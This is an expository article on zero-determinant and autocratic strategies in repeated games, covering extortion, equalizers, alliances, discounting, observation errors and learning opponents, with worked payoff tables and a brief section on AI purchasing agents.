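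Rock-paper-scissors fails the test. Suppose a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. One player's gain is always the other's loss, so the only relations worth enforcing fix X's score at some number r and Y's at −r. Every move can win or lose, so a move that always scores at least r exists only if r is −1 or less, and a move that never scores more than r exists only if r is 1 or more. No value of r meets both conditions.

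Yet X can fix both scores in rock-paper-scissors by choosing each move a third of the time. Its expected payoff is then 0 in every round against any opponent. This does not contradict Ueda's theorem, which rules out only strategies that respond to the last round's payoffs in the way just described, because X's random choice does not depend on the last round. Ueda and Fujita (2025), in *Zero-determinant strategies in repeated continuously-relaxed games*, bring such cases into the theory by treating a mix of moves as a single action. They prove that this widens the range of relations a player can enforce.

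Passing the test can also mean very little. Ueda adds two moves to rock-paper-scissors that pay both players 0 whatever the opponent plays. The larger game has a zero-determinant strategy, but X carries it out by playing only the added moves, so both players always get 0.

In a symmetric two-player game, both players have the same moves and the same payoffs. Ueda proves that X can force equal scores in such a game unless it contains a cycle like the one in rock-paper-scissors, where every move loses to another move in the cycle. Without a cycle, some move never earns less than the opponent's, and some move never earns more. X forces equal scores by switching between these two moves. In the prisoner's dilemma, they are defecting and cooperating, and the resulting strategy is tit-for-tat.

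### Prices, quantities and other continuous choices

Many decisions, such as how much to produce or pay, allow a range of values. *Autocratic strategies for iterated games with arbitrary action spaces* (2015) shows that X can still force relations in such games, using strategies that McAvoy and Hauert call autocratic. X needs only two of its actions, provided they meet the condition above and the deviations are bounded, while Y may use any action. With two actions, one can list every strategy that enforces a given relation, but McAvoy and Hauert note that this is impossible with three or more.

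*Autocratic strategies in Cournot oligopoly game* (Ueda, Yagi and Ichinose, 2025) applies the method to a standard model of competition between a few firms. Each firm chooses how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. In the paper's numerical example, the price is 2 minus total output, but never less than 0. Each unit costs 1 to make, and each firm can produce at most 2.5 units.

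With two firms, the outputs that matter are these:

| Output of each firm | Price | Profit of each firm |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 (collusion) | 1.5 | 0.125 |
| 1/3 (Nash equilibrium) | 1.33 | 0.111 |
| 1/2 (perfect competition) | 1 | 0 |

In the Nash equilibrium, neither firm can gain by changing its output alone. If the firms could choose only between 1/4 and 1/3, they would be in a prisoner's dilemma, and X could extort Y or fix Y's profit. X can do neither when the firms can choose any output.

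X cannot fix Y's profit because two of Y's output levels give it different profits that X cannot affect. Y earns 0 if it produces nothing and loses 2 if it produces 2 units, since the price is then 0. Ueda and colleagues state the result for strategies that use two output levels, but this argument applies to every strategy X could use.

Extortion fails because Y can also make its own loss so large that X cannot lose proportionally more. Suppose X wants its profit to be χ times Y's, with χ greater than 1. If Y produces 2.5 units every round, it loses 2.5, so X would have to lose 2.5χ, but X can lose at most 2.5. Ueda and colleagues prove that no other baseline helps if X uses only two output levels, but they leave open whether a strategy with more levels could do better.

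In this market, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, X can fix its own payoff, but only at zero or at a loss. It can earn exactly 0 by producing nothing. X can also force its profit to equal Y's by switching between outputs of 1/2 and 2.5. At 1/2, X never earns less than Y: if Y produces less, both sell at a profit and X sells more, and if Y produces more, both sell at a loss and Y sells more. At 2.5, the price is 0 and X loses at least as much as Y.

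Ueda and colleagues tested this matching strategy in simulation against a learner that chose between the outputs 1/4 and 1/3. The learner settled on 1/4, from which they concluded that the strategy promotes collusion. But only the learner's output is collusive. X produces 1/2 in about 97 per cent of the rounds and 2.5 in the rest. The price is therefore at most 1.25, below the 1.33 of the Nash equilibrium, so customers would do better than if neither firm tried to control the other. Each firm earns 0.054 on average, about half its Nash profit.

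With a third firm, X can match only the average profit of its two rivals. In the simulation, neither of the two learners settled on the collusive output. While X produced its usual amount, each learner could gain at the other's expense by producing more. X's relation does not prevent this because it does not determine how the learners divide their combined profit. Each learner ended with about 0.040 a round, when both could have had 0.050.

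### Larger groups

The public goods game extends the prisoner's dilemma to n players. Each player decides whether to contribute one unit to a pot. The pot is multiplied by r, which is between 1 and n, and split equally among all players, including those who contributed nothing. If everyone contributes, each player earns r − 1 more than if nobody does.

*Zero-Determinant Strategies in the Iterated Public Goods Game* (Pan, Hao and colleagues, 2014) and *Zero-determinant alliances in multiplayer social dilemmas* (Hilbe, Traulsen and colleagues, 2014) independently derive what a single player can enforce. X can no longer enforce a relation with one opponent's payoff, only with the average payoff of the others, so the extortion factor compares X's gain with their average gain. The table applies the papers' formulas to r = 1.6.

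| Players | Values at which X can fix the others' average | Largest extortion factor |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 to 0.6 | no limit |
| 3 | 0.07 to 0.53 | 16 |
| 4 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 6 |
| 5 | 0.28 to 0.32 | 4.6 |
| 6 | none | 4 |
| 10 | none | 3.3 |
| 100 | none | 2.7 |

X loses control because it cannot stop the others from benefiting from one another's contributions. When only X contributes, each of the others gets r/n. When everyone except X contributes, each of the others gets r(n − 1)/n − 1. To fix their average payoff at some value, X must be able to keep it at or above that value by contributing, and at or below it by refusing, whatever the others do. This is possible only if r/n is at least r(n − 1)/n − 1. With three players the two amounts are 0.53 and 0.07, which meets the condition, but with six they are 0.27 and 0.33, which does not. In general, an equalizer exists only if n is at most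 2r/(r − 1).

The limit on extortion has the same cause. If all the others always contribute, X does best by never contributing, which earns it r(n − 1)/n. The others still get that amount minus the 1 unit each has paid. X cannot force a higher ratio than the one between these two gains, so the largest factor is

(n − 1)r / [(n − 1)r − n]

whenever r is greater than n/(n − 1). As the group grows, this falls towards r/(r − 1). A pot that multiplies contributions by very little allows a high factor even in a large group, but Pan and colleagues point out that there is then hardly anything to extort. In their published version, *Zero-Determinant Strategies in Iterated Public Goods Game* (2015), they recommend larger groups and larger returns to cooperation as ways to restrain an extortioner.

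Fairness, by contrast, can be enforced in a group of any size. X can match the others' average payoff by cooperating with a probability equal to the fraction of them who cooperated in the last round, a strategy Hilbe and colleagues call proportional tit-for-tat. It does not equalize the others' payoffs, so a member who never contributes still earns more than one who always does. *Zero-Determinant strategies in repeated multiplayer social dilemmas with discounted payoffs* (Govaert, 2019) extends these group results to games with a discount factor.

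Hilbe and colleagues showed that players can regain control by acting together, if each uses the same zero-determinant strategy. Pan and colleagues concluded in the 2014 version of their paper that several players could not jointly control the rest, but their 2015 version discusses joint control as a subject for further work. In a group of 100 with r = 1.6, an alliance of 23 can fix the outsiders' average payoff at some value. An alliance of 38 can fix it anywhere from 0 to 0.6, or extort by any factor. Extortion by any factor requires an alliance that makes up at least (r − 1)/r of the group.

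The allies do not need to communicate during the game. Each forces its own payoff relation with the rest of the group, and adding these relations gives the relation for the alliance. Copies of one program could form an alliance by running the same strategy.

Hilbe and colleagues also compared types of alliance in simulated seven-player games with r = 3, against outsiders who used random memory-one strategies. Extortionate alliances outscored the outsiders by the widest margin. But generous alliances, if large enough, earned the highest payoffs, because fair and extortionate players respond to defection by withholding contributions, which also hurts their allies.

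In some games even a large alliance has limited power. In the volunteer's dilemma, everyone receives a benefit b if at least one player pays a cost c. With b = 1.5 and c = 1, a player outside the alliance can always volunteer and earn 0.5. Nobody can earn more than 1.5, so no alliance can force an extortion factor above 3. An alliance can fix an outsider's score only at 0.5, and only if it includes every other player.

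### When several players enforce at once

If X and Y each force a relation, both relations hold, so the scores lie where the two lines meet. Two extortioners therefore end at mutual defection. An extortioner with a factor of 3 does better against a generous opponent with the same factor than against another extortioner, scoring 2.5 to the generous player's 1.5. If X extorts by a factor of 3 while Y uses an equalizer to hold X at 2, X scores 2 and Y scores 1.33. Y's strategy sets X's score, and X's extortion determines only how far Y's score falls below it.

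Ueda and Tanaka (2018), in *Linear algebraic structure of zero-determinant strategies in repeated games*, prove that players can never force payoff relations that contradict each other, for any number of players and moves. The game has to produce some set of average payoffs, and each enforced relation holds for those averages whatever the other players do. All the relations therefore have at least one solution in common, so a member of an alliance cannot sabotage it by enforcing an incompatible relation.

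Compatibility also limits which players can control a given score. If X can hold Z's score at either 1 or 2, no other player can fix Z's score, because X could always choose a different value. This gives a second proof that X cannot fix its own score in the prisoner's dilemma, because Y can fix it anywhere from 1 to 3. Press and Dyson suggest that two players who both know this could agree to set each other's scores to 3. Neither could then gain by defecting, and each could punish the other for breaking the agreement.

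The lines may also coincide. If both players use tit-for-tat, each forces their scores to be equal, but the scores themselves depend on the opening moves. The players score 3 each if both open by cooperating, 1 each if both open by defecting, and 2.5 each if they open differently and then take turns exploiting each other.

With three or more moves, one player may be able to enforce two relations at once and so fix both scores. Ueda and Tanaka give an example in which every outcome pays both players 0 except when one plays the first move and the other plays the second. X can hold both scores at 0 by always playing the third move. In a symmetric two-player game, X can fix both scores only at the same number. If X could fix its own score at 3 and Y's at 1, Y could use the same strategy to fix Y's score at 3 and X's at 1, which would be a contradiction.

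## Does the guarantee survive a short game, errors and longer memory?

The relations in the last section come from an endless game in which X sees every move correctly. X can still force most of them when the game lasts only a few rounds on average, provided it adjusts its probabilities and opens with the right move. Errors limit X more than a short game does. If X sometimes misreads Y's moves, it can force only a weaker version of extortion. A longer memory does not let X force any additional relations between the scores.

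### Games that may end

In an endless game, the opening move has no effect on the average. If the game continues with probability δ after each round, the opening round carries a weight of 1 − δ, which is a tenth of the total when δ is 0.9. Ichinose and Masuda (2018), in *Zero-determinant strategies in finitely repeated games*, work out how X must allow for this. The endless game required X's chance of cooperating to change in proportion to the deviation. Now the same requirement applies to a weighted average:

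δ × (chance of cooperating in the next round) + (1 − δ) × (chance of cooperating in the first round)

We can treat the game as restarting whenever it ends, so X's next move is a reply with probability δ and an opening move with probability 1 − δ.

For extortion by a factor of 3, the four averages must equal the old probabilities, 11/13, 1/2, 7/26 and 0. The last can be 0 only if X never cooperates after mutual defection and opens by defecting. X's other three probabilities are then the old ones divided by δ. With δ at 0.9, X's strategy is (0.940, 0.556, 0.299, 0). Against a Y that always cooperates or always defects, both scores are exactly the same as in the endless game. The expected miss is zero, whereas Ueda's bound for a fixed number of rounds allowed a small one.

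If X uses these four probabilities but opens by cooperating, a Y that always defects scores 1.8 and X scores 0.8, because Y gains more in the first round than later play can cancel.

As δ falls, dividing by it eventually pushes X's first probability above 1. X can delay this by taking a larger step, but that lowers its second probability, which can't go below 0. For a factor of 3, the lowest δ that works is 9/13, or 3.25 rounds on average. At that δ, X's only remaining strategy is (1, 0, 7/9, 0).

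Ichinose and Masuda find that equalizers, extortionate strategies and generous strategies all become possible at the same discount factor, the larger of

(T − R)/(T − P) and (P − S)/(R − S)

With the standard payoffs these are 1/2 and 1/3, so the threshold is 1/2, an average of two rounds. An equalizer exists at exactly 1/2, but extortionate and generous strategies need a slightly longer game. An extortioner must open by defecting, and a generous player must open by cooperating. An equalizer may open either way, but its opening affects the score it fixes.

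At δ = 1/2 the only equalizer is (1, 0, 1/2, 0), so X can choose only its probability of cooperating in the first round. Y's score is fixed at 1 plus twice that probability. If X opens by cooperating, a Y that always cooperates gets 3 in every round. A Y that always defects gets 5 in the first round and 1 in every later one, and because the first round carries half the weight, Y's score is again 3.

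An extortioner's demands depend on the length of the game as well. This table applies Ichinose and Masuda's formula to the standard payoffs.

| Discount factor | Average number of rounds | Smallest extortion factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | none possible |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 6 |
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 2.88 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 1.83 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.31 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1.03 |

As games get shorter, mild extortion becomes impossible before harsh extortion does. Because an extortioner opens by defecting, its weighted average can never exceed δ, even if it is certain to cooperate next. After mutual cooperation, X's last move counts as 1, so the average is at least 1 − δ below it. The deviation from the relation has to be large enough to match that drop, but mutual cooperation hardly deviates from the relation when the extortion factor is close to 1.

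### Why equal scores need an endless game

Suppose X wants equal scores in a game that may end. If Y always defects, Y earns at least as much as X in every round, so the scores are equal only if X defects in every round, including the first. If Y always cooperates, X must cooperate in every round to keep the scores equal. X has to choose its first move before it knows which Y it faces, so no strategy guarantees equal scores against both.

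The failure is small in long games. Under tit-for-tat, Y can outscore X by at most 5(1 − δ) points a round, or 0.05 when δ is 0.99. An X that wants roughly equal scores can still use tit-for-tat.

Dimou and McAvoy prove a more general result for symmetric games. When X can force a relation that treats the two players alike, either X can do it by playing the same mix of moves in every round, or the game must be endless. Holding the sum of the scores at 5, as in the last section, also requires an endless game.

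Equal scores can be easier to force when the players' payoffs differ. In one of Dimou and McAvoy's examples, a player who cooperates loses 1 point, but X's cooperation gives Y 3 points and Y's gives X only 2. By their formula, X can force equal scores whenever δ is at least 3/4. X's move shifts the difference between the scores by 4 points and Y's shifts it by only 3, so X can more than offset Y's effect. Fairness could also mean keeping the scores in the proportion that mutual cooperation produces, 1 point for X to 2 for Y, but forcing that relation again requires an endless game.

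### What a longer memory adds

All these thresholds are for memory-one strategies. A player that remembered more might force a relation in a shorter game, or force one that no memory-one strategy can. Dimou and McAvoy settle whether this is possible for every game with two players and finitely many moves.

They start from a condition that McAvoy and Hauert had found, which they call next-round correction. X attaches a number, called a potential, to each of its own moves. The condition requires that in every outcome

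deviation = potential of X's current move − δ × expected potential of its next move − (1 − δ) × expected potential of its opening move

In the example with δ = 0.9, cooperating has a potential of −26 and defecting 0. After mutual cooperation, the right-hand side is −26 + 0.9 × 0.940 × 26 = −4, which is the deviation for that outcome. In the discounted sum over rounds, the potentials cancel and the expected deviation is zero.

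This condition is sufficient but not necessary. Like Ueda's test, it misses cases such as rock-paper-scissors, where X fixes the scores by choosing its moves at random. Dimou and McAvoy cover these cases by attaching potentials to X's mixes of moves as well as to single moves.

The strategies that go with this broader condition are called reactive learning strategies. X's next mix of moves depends on Y's last move and X's own last mix, regardless of which move X drew from it. In the extortion example, X starts with a 0 per cent chance of cooperating. If Y cooperates twice, the chance rises to 30 and then 49 per cent. If Y then defects, it falls to 27 per cent. In a two-point strategy, X only adjusts the balance between two fixed options, here cooperating and defecting.

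Dimou and McAvoy's main theorem is that if any strategy can force a relation, however long its memory, a two-point reactive learning strategy can force it too, at the same discount factor. They construct the two options from the original strategy. After any series of moves by Y, the rest of the game has to contribute a certain expected deviation to bring the total to zero. The two options are X's mixes at the histories where this amount is at, or close to, its largest and its smallest. X can make up every amount in between by shifting between them.

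Such a player can carry forward slightly more than "one round of memory" suggests, because its current mix can depend on everything Y has done so far. But for equalizers and for extortionate and generous strategies in the prisoner's dilemma, the two options are cooperating and defecting, so an ordinary memory-one strategy is enough. Ichinose and Masuda's thresholds therefore hold for strategies with any length of memory.

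The theorem also gives the minimum discount factor. Each of the two options produces a range of deviations, depending on Y's move. For extortion by a factor of 3, cooperating gives −13 to −4 and defecting gives 0 to 7. The gap between these ranges is 4, their lower ends are 13 apart and their upper ends are 11 apart. The minimum is 1 minus the gap divided by the larger of the other two distances:

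1 − 4/13 = 9/13

When a player tries to enforce equal scores, their score minus the opponent's ranges from −5 to 0 in a round where they cooperate and from 0 to 5 in a round where they defect. The two ranges meet at 0, so the gap between them is 0 and the minimum discount factor is 1.

Mixing moves can lower the minimum discount factor. In one of Dimou and McAvoy's examples, one move gives deviations of 4 or 1 and the other gives −1 or 0. If X chooses between these two moves, it needs a discount factor of at least 3/4, or four rounds on average. If X replaces the first move with an even mix of the two, 2/3 is enough, or three rounds on average.

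X can find the best pair by linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints. It writes the deviations in a table with a row for each of its moves and a column for each of Y's, then looks for a mix of rows with no negative entry and a mix with no positive entry. If both exist, X can force the relation in a long enough game, and a further linear program finds the minimum discount factor and the strategy. The computing time grows only polynomially with the size of the table, so a software agent that knows the payoffs can do the calculation easily. A direct search through longer memories would soon become impractical, because even with two moves per player, a strategy that remembers five rounds has 1,024 probabilities.

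The theorem concerns averages of quantities that depend on one round at a time, as scores do. *Memory-two zero-determinant strategies in repeated games* (Ueda, 2020) shows that a player who remembers two rounds can also force relations between payoffs in successive rounds. If X's payoff in each round is multiplied by Y's payoff in the next round minus 1, one such strategy holds the average of these products at zero. The relation held in simulations of 100,000 rounds in which Ueda varied Y's strategy. A player who remembers n rounds can force relations that span n rounds. These relations constrain the order in which payoffs arrive, so they are of little use to a player who cares only about its score.

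### Regions instead of lines

X can also settle for a bound on the scores. Dimou and McAvoy illustrate this with a generous relation:

3 − s_X = 2(3 − s_Y)

The deviation is now X's shortfall from 3, minus twice Y's shortfall from 3. It is 0 after mutual cooperation, 7 when only X cooperates, −8 when only Y cooperates and −2 after mutual defection.

Suppose X multiplies the two negative numbers by 1.2 and forces the average of the altered numbers to zero. The true average is then zero or more, so X's shortfall is always at least twice Y's. With a multiplier of 0.8, the shortfall is always at most twice Y's. In each case, the possible scores now fill a region on one side of the original line. If Y always defects, X's shortfall is 2.3 times Y's with the first multiplier and 1.7 times with the second.

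Dimou and McAvoy call these constraints non-affine, because the altered numbers are no longer a weighted sum of the two payoffs plus a constant. X still forces an exact equation on the altered numbers, but this gives only an inequality for the scores. X also cannot force the scores onto any curve it chooses. For example, it cannot in general make one score equal the square of the other. In the three cases Dimou and McAvoy plot, with multipliers of 0.8, 1 and 1.2, a selfish Y still does best by bringing about mutual cooperation. If X cares mainly about Y's incentives, it may therefore not need to enforce an exact linear relationship between the scores.

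### When X misreads Y's moves

*Extortion under Uncertainty* (Hao, Rong and Zhou, 2014) studies a game in which each player sees only a signal of the other's move, and the signal is sometimes wrong. A player's payoff depends on its own move and the signal, so the player cannot detect a wrong signal from its payoff. In the numbers below, 5, 3, 1 and 0 are the average payoffs for each pair of actual moves.

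If X misreads Y's move with probability η, its chance of cooperating after mutual cooperation changes from p₁ to (1 − η)p₁ + ηp₂, because it sometimes believes that Y defected. The other three probabilities become similar averages, and all four averages must now meet the condition that applied to the original probabilities. Y's misreadings don't affect this condition, because the payoff relation must hold whatever Y does.

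Hao and colleagues prove that even rare errors make extortion above the mutual-defection payoff impossible for a memory-one player. In a game that may end, it is impossible however much X remembers. To maintain the extortionate payoff relation against a Y that always defects, X must never cooperate with it. But if X can misread Y's moves, any series of signals might have come from such a Y, so X could never cooperate with anyone. A Y that always cooperated would then score 0 while X scored 5, which breaks the relation.

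Weak extortion survives, in which X's gain above a higher baseline is χ times Y's. If X misreads one move in ten in an endless game, χ = 3 requires a baseline of at least 1.44. At that baseline, if Y always cooperates, Y scores 2.15 and X scores 3.57. But if Y always defects, Y scores 1.27 and X only 0.93. X still gains three points for each point Y gains, but it can no longer be sure of doing at least as well as Y.

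*Conditions for the existence of zero-determinant strategies under observation errors in repeated games* (Mamiya, Miyagawa and Ichinose, 2021) derives exact limits for games with both errors and discounting. Mamiya and Ichinose had earlier shown that zero-determinant strategies exist in such games, but illustrated the conditions only with numerical examples. The table applies the 2021 formulas to the standard payoffs.

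| Moves X misreads | Scores X can fix for Y | Minimum discount factor for an equalizer | Smallest factor, endless game | Smallest factor, δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 3 | 0.50 | 1 | 1.31 |
| 1% | 1.01 to 2.98 | 0.51 | 1.05 | 1.38 |
| 5% | 1.06 to 2.89 | 0.55 | 1.30 | 1.74 |
| 10% | 1.13 to 2.75 | 0.61 | 1.77 | 2.44 |
| 20% | 1.33 to 2.33 | 0.77 | 4.33 | 7.76 |

Equalizers and all relations in which the scores rise together become impossible when X misreads 2/7 of the moves, or about 29 per cent. Below that limit, the baseline must lie strictly between 1 and 3, which excludes the original generous and extortionate strategies. X also cannot guarantee equal scores, even in an endless game.

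These results concern exact relations, and the practical loss from rare errors is small. Suppose X misreads one move in a hundred and plays the original strategy (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0) without correction. If Y always cooperates, X's gain is 3.09 times Y's instead of 3. If Y always defects, Y averages 0.03 points per round more than X. If X misreads 10 per cent of moves, the ratio rises to 4.2 and Y's lead to 0.27, so the uncorrected strategy is no longer close to its target.

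X's own moves may also misfire. Hao and colleagues say that their analysis extends easily to this case, but do not work it out. If one in ten of X's moves comes out as its opposite, X's chance of cooperating always stays between 0.1 and 0.9. An extortioner needs that chance to be 0 after mutual defection, so exact extortion again fails. In an endless game, X can then fix Y's score only at values between 1.4 and 2.7, a narrower range than when X misreads 10 per cent of Y's moves. Misfires by Y do not break the relation, because they only turn Y's strategy into a different one, and the relation holds against every strategy Y might use.

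It is less clear whether a longer memory would help X in an endless game where X can misread moves. Dimou and McAvoy's theorem assumes perfect observation, and they note that the link between memory and control may change without it.

### What an AI agent would need

Extortion doesn't need many rounds. A purchasing agent that deals with the same supplier ten times on average can extort by any factor of 1.31 or more, if it sees every move correctly. But it has to know roughly how long the relationship will last. If it uses the strategy for δ = 0.9 when the true δ is 0.5, a supplier that always cooperates scores 0.66 and the purchasing agent scores 4.56. The supplier would score 1 by always defecting, so it no longer has the incentive to cooperate that extortion relies on.

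The agent also has to recognise its counterpart from one deal to the next, and the counterpart's actions must not affect the chance that the game ends. A supplier that can leave and come back under a new name can defect in the first round, when a generous buyer cooperates, collect 5 points and start again. It can't exploit an extortioner this way, because an extortioner opens by defecting.

Observation is likely to be the harder requirement. In the prisoner's dilemma a defection is easy to see, but a supplier's defection might be a hidden fault or a misleading claim about stock. The models of error assume X misreads moves at a fixed, known rate, but a supplier that can disguise its defections controls that rate. Against the equalizer (2/3, 0, 2/3, 1/3), a Y that always defects while appearing to cooperate scores 3.67 instead of 2, and X scores 0.33.

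## Where does a learning opponent end up?

If X extorts by a factor of 3 in the standard game, the scores can lie anywhere on a line from 1 each to about 3.73 for X and 1.91 for Y. Y's play determines where on that line they fall. A learner that compares the long-run results of different strategies usually moves to the high-scoring end, while one that judges each move by its immediate payoff stays at the low end. Against an equalizer, a learner has no reason to change its strategy.

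### Learning in small steps

Press and Dyson tried extortion by a factor of 5 on a simple learner, Y. Y began by always defecting, then repeatedly changed its four probabilities by small amounts in a direction that raised its own score. Many directions do this, and Y may find some probabilities easier to change than others, so they ran the test with ten sets of weights. Every run ended at 3.94 for X and 1.59 for Y, the scores when Y always cooperates, and so did every run in a much larger batch. Policy-gradient methods in machine learning improve their scores in a similar way, and researchers also use them as opponents for trained enforcers.

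Such a learner can get stuck at the first step. While both players always defect, only Y's response to mutual defection matters. Suppose X plays the factor-3 strategy (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0) and Y cooperates once. Y gets 0 in that round instead of 1. X then starts cooperating with probability 7/26 and, while Y defects, continues with probability 1/2 each round, so on average Y gains 7/13 of a round in which X cooperates and Y defects. Such a round gives Y 4 points more than mutual defection, so Y gains 28/13 points on average. Subtracting the 1 point Y gave up leaves a net gain of 15/13, or about 1.15 points.

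For any prisoner's dilemma, Press and Dyson's formula for this gain is

(T − S)(T + S − 2P) / [(P − S) + χ(T − P)]

Only T + S − 2P can be negative, so it determines the sign. Y's attempt replaces some rounds of mutual defection with rounds in which exactly one player cooperates, which changes the players' combined payoff in each of those rounds from 2P to T + S. Since extortion makes X's gain a positive multiple of Y's, both gain if T + S is greater than 2P and both lose if it is less.

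With the standard payoffs, T + S is 5 and 2P is 2, so the first step raises Y's score. The gain shrinks as extortion gets harsher, from 1.15 points at a factor of 3 to 0.71 at a factor of 5 and 0.04 at a factor of 100. A greedy extortioner may therefore have to wait a long time at mutual defection before Y learns anything.

### Chen and Zinger's theorem

Press and Dyson conjectured, but did not prove, that Y can always reach its highest score through a series of small improvements. Even if such a path exists, Y might take a different one and stop at a local maximum, a strategy that no small change improves although a very different strategy would score higher. Chen and Zinger (2014), in *The Robustness of Zero-Determinant Strategies in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, ruled this out for a large class of games.

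An adapting path is a smooth route through Y's strategies along which Y's score always rises, and which continues as far as it can. If T + S lies between 2P and 2R, and X's line slopes upwards, as it does for extortion, generous strategies and tit-for-tat, then every adapting path provably leads to the highest scores on the line, so X does not need to know which path Y will take.

In the proof, Chen and Zinger examine how Y's score changes with each of its four probabilities of cooperating. They show that each rate of change is a product of factors that are linear in each of the other three probabilities. Such a function takes its extreme values at the corners of the cube of possible probabilities, so they only need to check eight corners. None of the rates is negative. Y's score therefore never falls when it cooperates more often after any outcome, so there are no local peaks where it could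 get stuck.

Y doesn't have to become an unconditional cooperator. Against tit-for-tat, it only has to keep cooperating after mutual cooperation, because that is then the only outcome. Against the factor-3 extortioner, it must also cooperate after rounds where only it cooperated. What it would do after defecting no longer affects the scores.

When X's line slopes downwards, Y's learning lowers X's score. For example, the strategy (2/3, 1, 0, 1) holds the sum of the scores at 5. If Y learns to defect every time, X ends up always cooperating, and Y takes all 5 points.

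*Adapting paths against zero-determinant strategies in repeated prisoner's dilemma games* (Miyagawa, Mamiya and Ichinose, 2021) extends the theorem to games that may end. The result relies on the same assumption about T + S and requires a discount factor above the threshold at which these strategies exist, which is 1/2 for the standard payoffs. The paper's definition of an adapting path allows jumps of any size, so a path can only end at the overall best score. The useful part of the proof concerns small changes. Cooperating more after any outcome still never lowers Y's score, but cooperating more in the first round sometimes lowers it while Y's later replies are still poor. Once those replies have improved as far as they can, cooperating in the first round also raises Y's score, and Y again ends at full cooperation.

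Both theorems assume that Y knows its exact long-run score for every strategy it considers, but in practice Y has to estimate these scores from play. Against the factor-3 extortioner, a Y that always cooperates scores 1.91, and one that cooperates at random 90% of the time scores 1.84. Over 1,000 rounds, luck typically shifts the first figure by 0.09, so a learner that tries each strategy once for 1,000 rounds will often rank them wrongly. The theorems do not cover how long learning takes, and X earns little more than 1 point a round until Y has made some progress.

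### Games in which the climb fails

The definition of a prisoner's dilemma does not require T + S to exceed 2P. Chen and Zinger say they confirm the conjecture in all cases, but they mean all games that meet their assumptions. These assumptions exclude exactly the games where Press and Dyson's first step loses points.

Raising R from 3 to 4 and P from 1 to 3, while leaving T at 5 and S at 0, gives such a game. It is still a prisoner's dilemma, but T + S, which is 5, is now less than 2P, which is 6. To extort by a factor of 3, X enforces s_X − 3 = 3(s_Y − 3). If Y cooperates once after mutual defection, it loses 3 points. X then cooperates for 11/9 of a round on average, and each such round gives Y 2 extra points, so Y regains only 22/9 points, a net loss of 5/9 of a point.

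The table shows Y's score against the factor-3 extortioner in both games if Y cooperates at random with a fixed probability.

| Y's chance of cooperating | Y's score, standard payoffs | Y's score, R = 4 and P = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.25 | 1.275 | 2.938 |
| 0.5 | 1.521 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 1.734 | 3.156 |
| 1 | 1.909 | 3.385 |

In the altered game, Y must cooperate in more than half of the rounds to do better than it would by always defecting. A learner that starts at full defection and makes only small changes that raise its payoff never reaches that level of cooperation, although full cooperation would give it more.

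Mirani and McAvoy (2021), in *Payoff landscapes and the robustness of selfish optimization in iterated games*, tested the same game with learners that started from random strategies. X used 100 different zero-determinant strategies with upward-sloping lines, and 100 learners faced each one. Against every strategy, some learners ended at mutual defection, about 15 per cent on average, and the rest found the best score. X can therefore expect most learners to cooperate in such a game, but can't guarantee that any particular learner will.

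Extortion has a further weakness when T + S is below 2P. The line of payoffs that X enforces then extends below the mutual-defection payoff, where a factor-3 extortioner loses three points for every point Y loses. Chen and Fu (2023) point out in *Steering control of payoff-maximizing players in adaptive learning dynamics* that Pavlov can outscore an extortioner in such games. In the altered game, Pavlov scores 2.83 and the factor-3 extortioner scores 2.48, although both would have scored 3 from mutual defection.

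These payoffs occur in ordinary situations. T + S is below 2P whenever, compared with mutual defection, a player loses more by being exploited than it gains by exploiting the other player. A supplier is in this position if one unpaid shipment could bankrupt it but cheating a customer would bring only a modest profit.

Learners can also stop short of the best result when T + S exceeds 2R, which means players score more by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating. Mirani and McAvoy had X play a strategy that forces equal scores, with payoffs T = 7, R = 2, P = 0 and S = −1. Out of 100,000 learners, 84,247 reached the best result, 2.79 for each player. The others stopped at 2.67 or at mutual cooperation, which gives each player 2.

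With the standard payoffs, the theorem's guarantee holds only for X players that use zero-determinant strategies. Mirani and McAvoy give the example of the memory-one strategy (0.997, 0.005, 0.018, 0.015), which does not force the two players' scores onto an exact line. Y's best reply is to cooperate, which gives Y 2.57 and X 3.29. But about 61 per cent of learners ended at constant defection, where Y scored 1.06 and X scored 0.99. The slope of Y's score at their starting points led these learners away from the better reply.

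Occasional mistakes help Y learn. Mirani and McAvoy had Y sometimes make the opposite of its intended move, so that it kept experiencing every outcome. Every learner then found its best score against 1,000 randomly chosen memory-one strategies in each of three games, though some first spent a long time near the poor result they would otherwise have ended up with. When Y instead tried random changes to its strategy, larger changes improved the average result but gave a worse one about one time in six.

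### Equalizers give a learner nothing to follow

Against an equalizer, Y's score is the same whatever strategy Y plays, so there is no slope for a learner to climb. Mirani and McAvoy prove that, apart from the strategy that always repeats its own last move, equalizers are the only memory-one strategies that can leave Y without a slope when all of Y's probabilities are strictly between 0 and 1. Against any other memory-one strategy, a learner that climbs the slope of its score continues until at least one of its probabilities reaches 0 or 1.

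When a learner, Y, plays against an equalizer, X, its estimates of its own score vary only by chance, and if it acts on them, its strategy drifts. The drift doesn't lower Y's score, but when X plays (2/3, 0, 2/3, 1/3), it can move X's score anywhere from 0.75 to 3.67.

If X is slightly wrong about Y's payoffs, Y's strategy will drift in a particular direction. If X assumes that mutual cooperation is worth 3 to Y, Y will slowly learn to avoid it when it is actually worth 2.9 and to seek it when it is worth 3.1.

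### How far ahead the learner looks

Reinforcement learners usually discount future rewards, even if the game has no end. Q-learning, a standard method, keeps a table of estimates of the total discounted reward from each action in each situation. If Y treats the outcome of the last round as the situation, and X's strategy stays fixed, Y can find its best policy, which depends on how much Y discounts future rewards.

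Return to the standard payoffs and the strategy (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0). Cooperating after mutual defection costs Y 1 point now, and the 28/13 points it gets back come later. If Y multiplies rewards by a factor g for each round of delay, the return is worth only

4 × (7/26)g / (1 − g/2)

This is less than 1 when g is below 26/41, or about 0.63. Y then learns to always defect, and both players score 1. By the same kind of calculation, always cooperating is best only when g is at least 0.89. Between these values, Y's best policy is to cooperate after some outcomes and defect after others, so the scores fall short of the highest point on the line.

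X can make cooperation worthwhile for a more impatient learner by reacting faster, which means using a larger step size. The strategy (9/13, 0, 7/13, 0) enforces the same line with the largest possible step size, and against it always cooperating is already best when g is 0.77.
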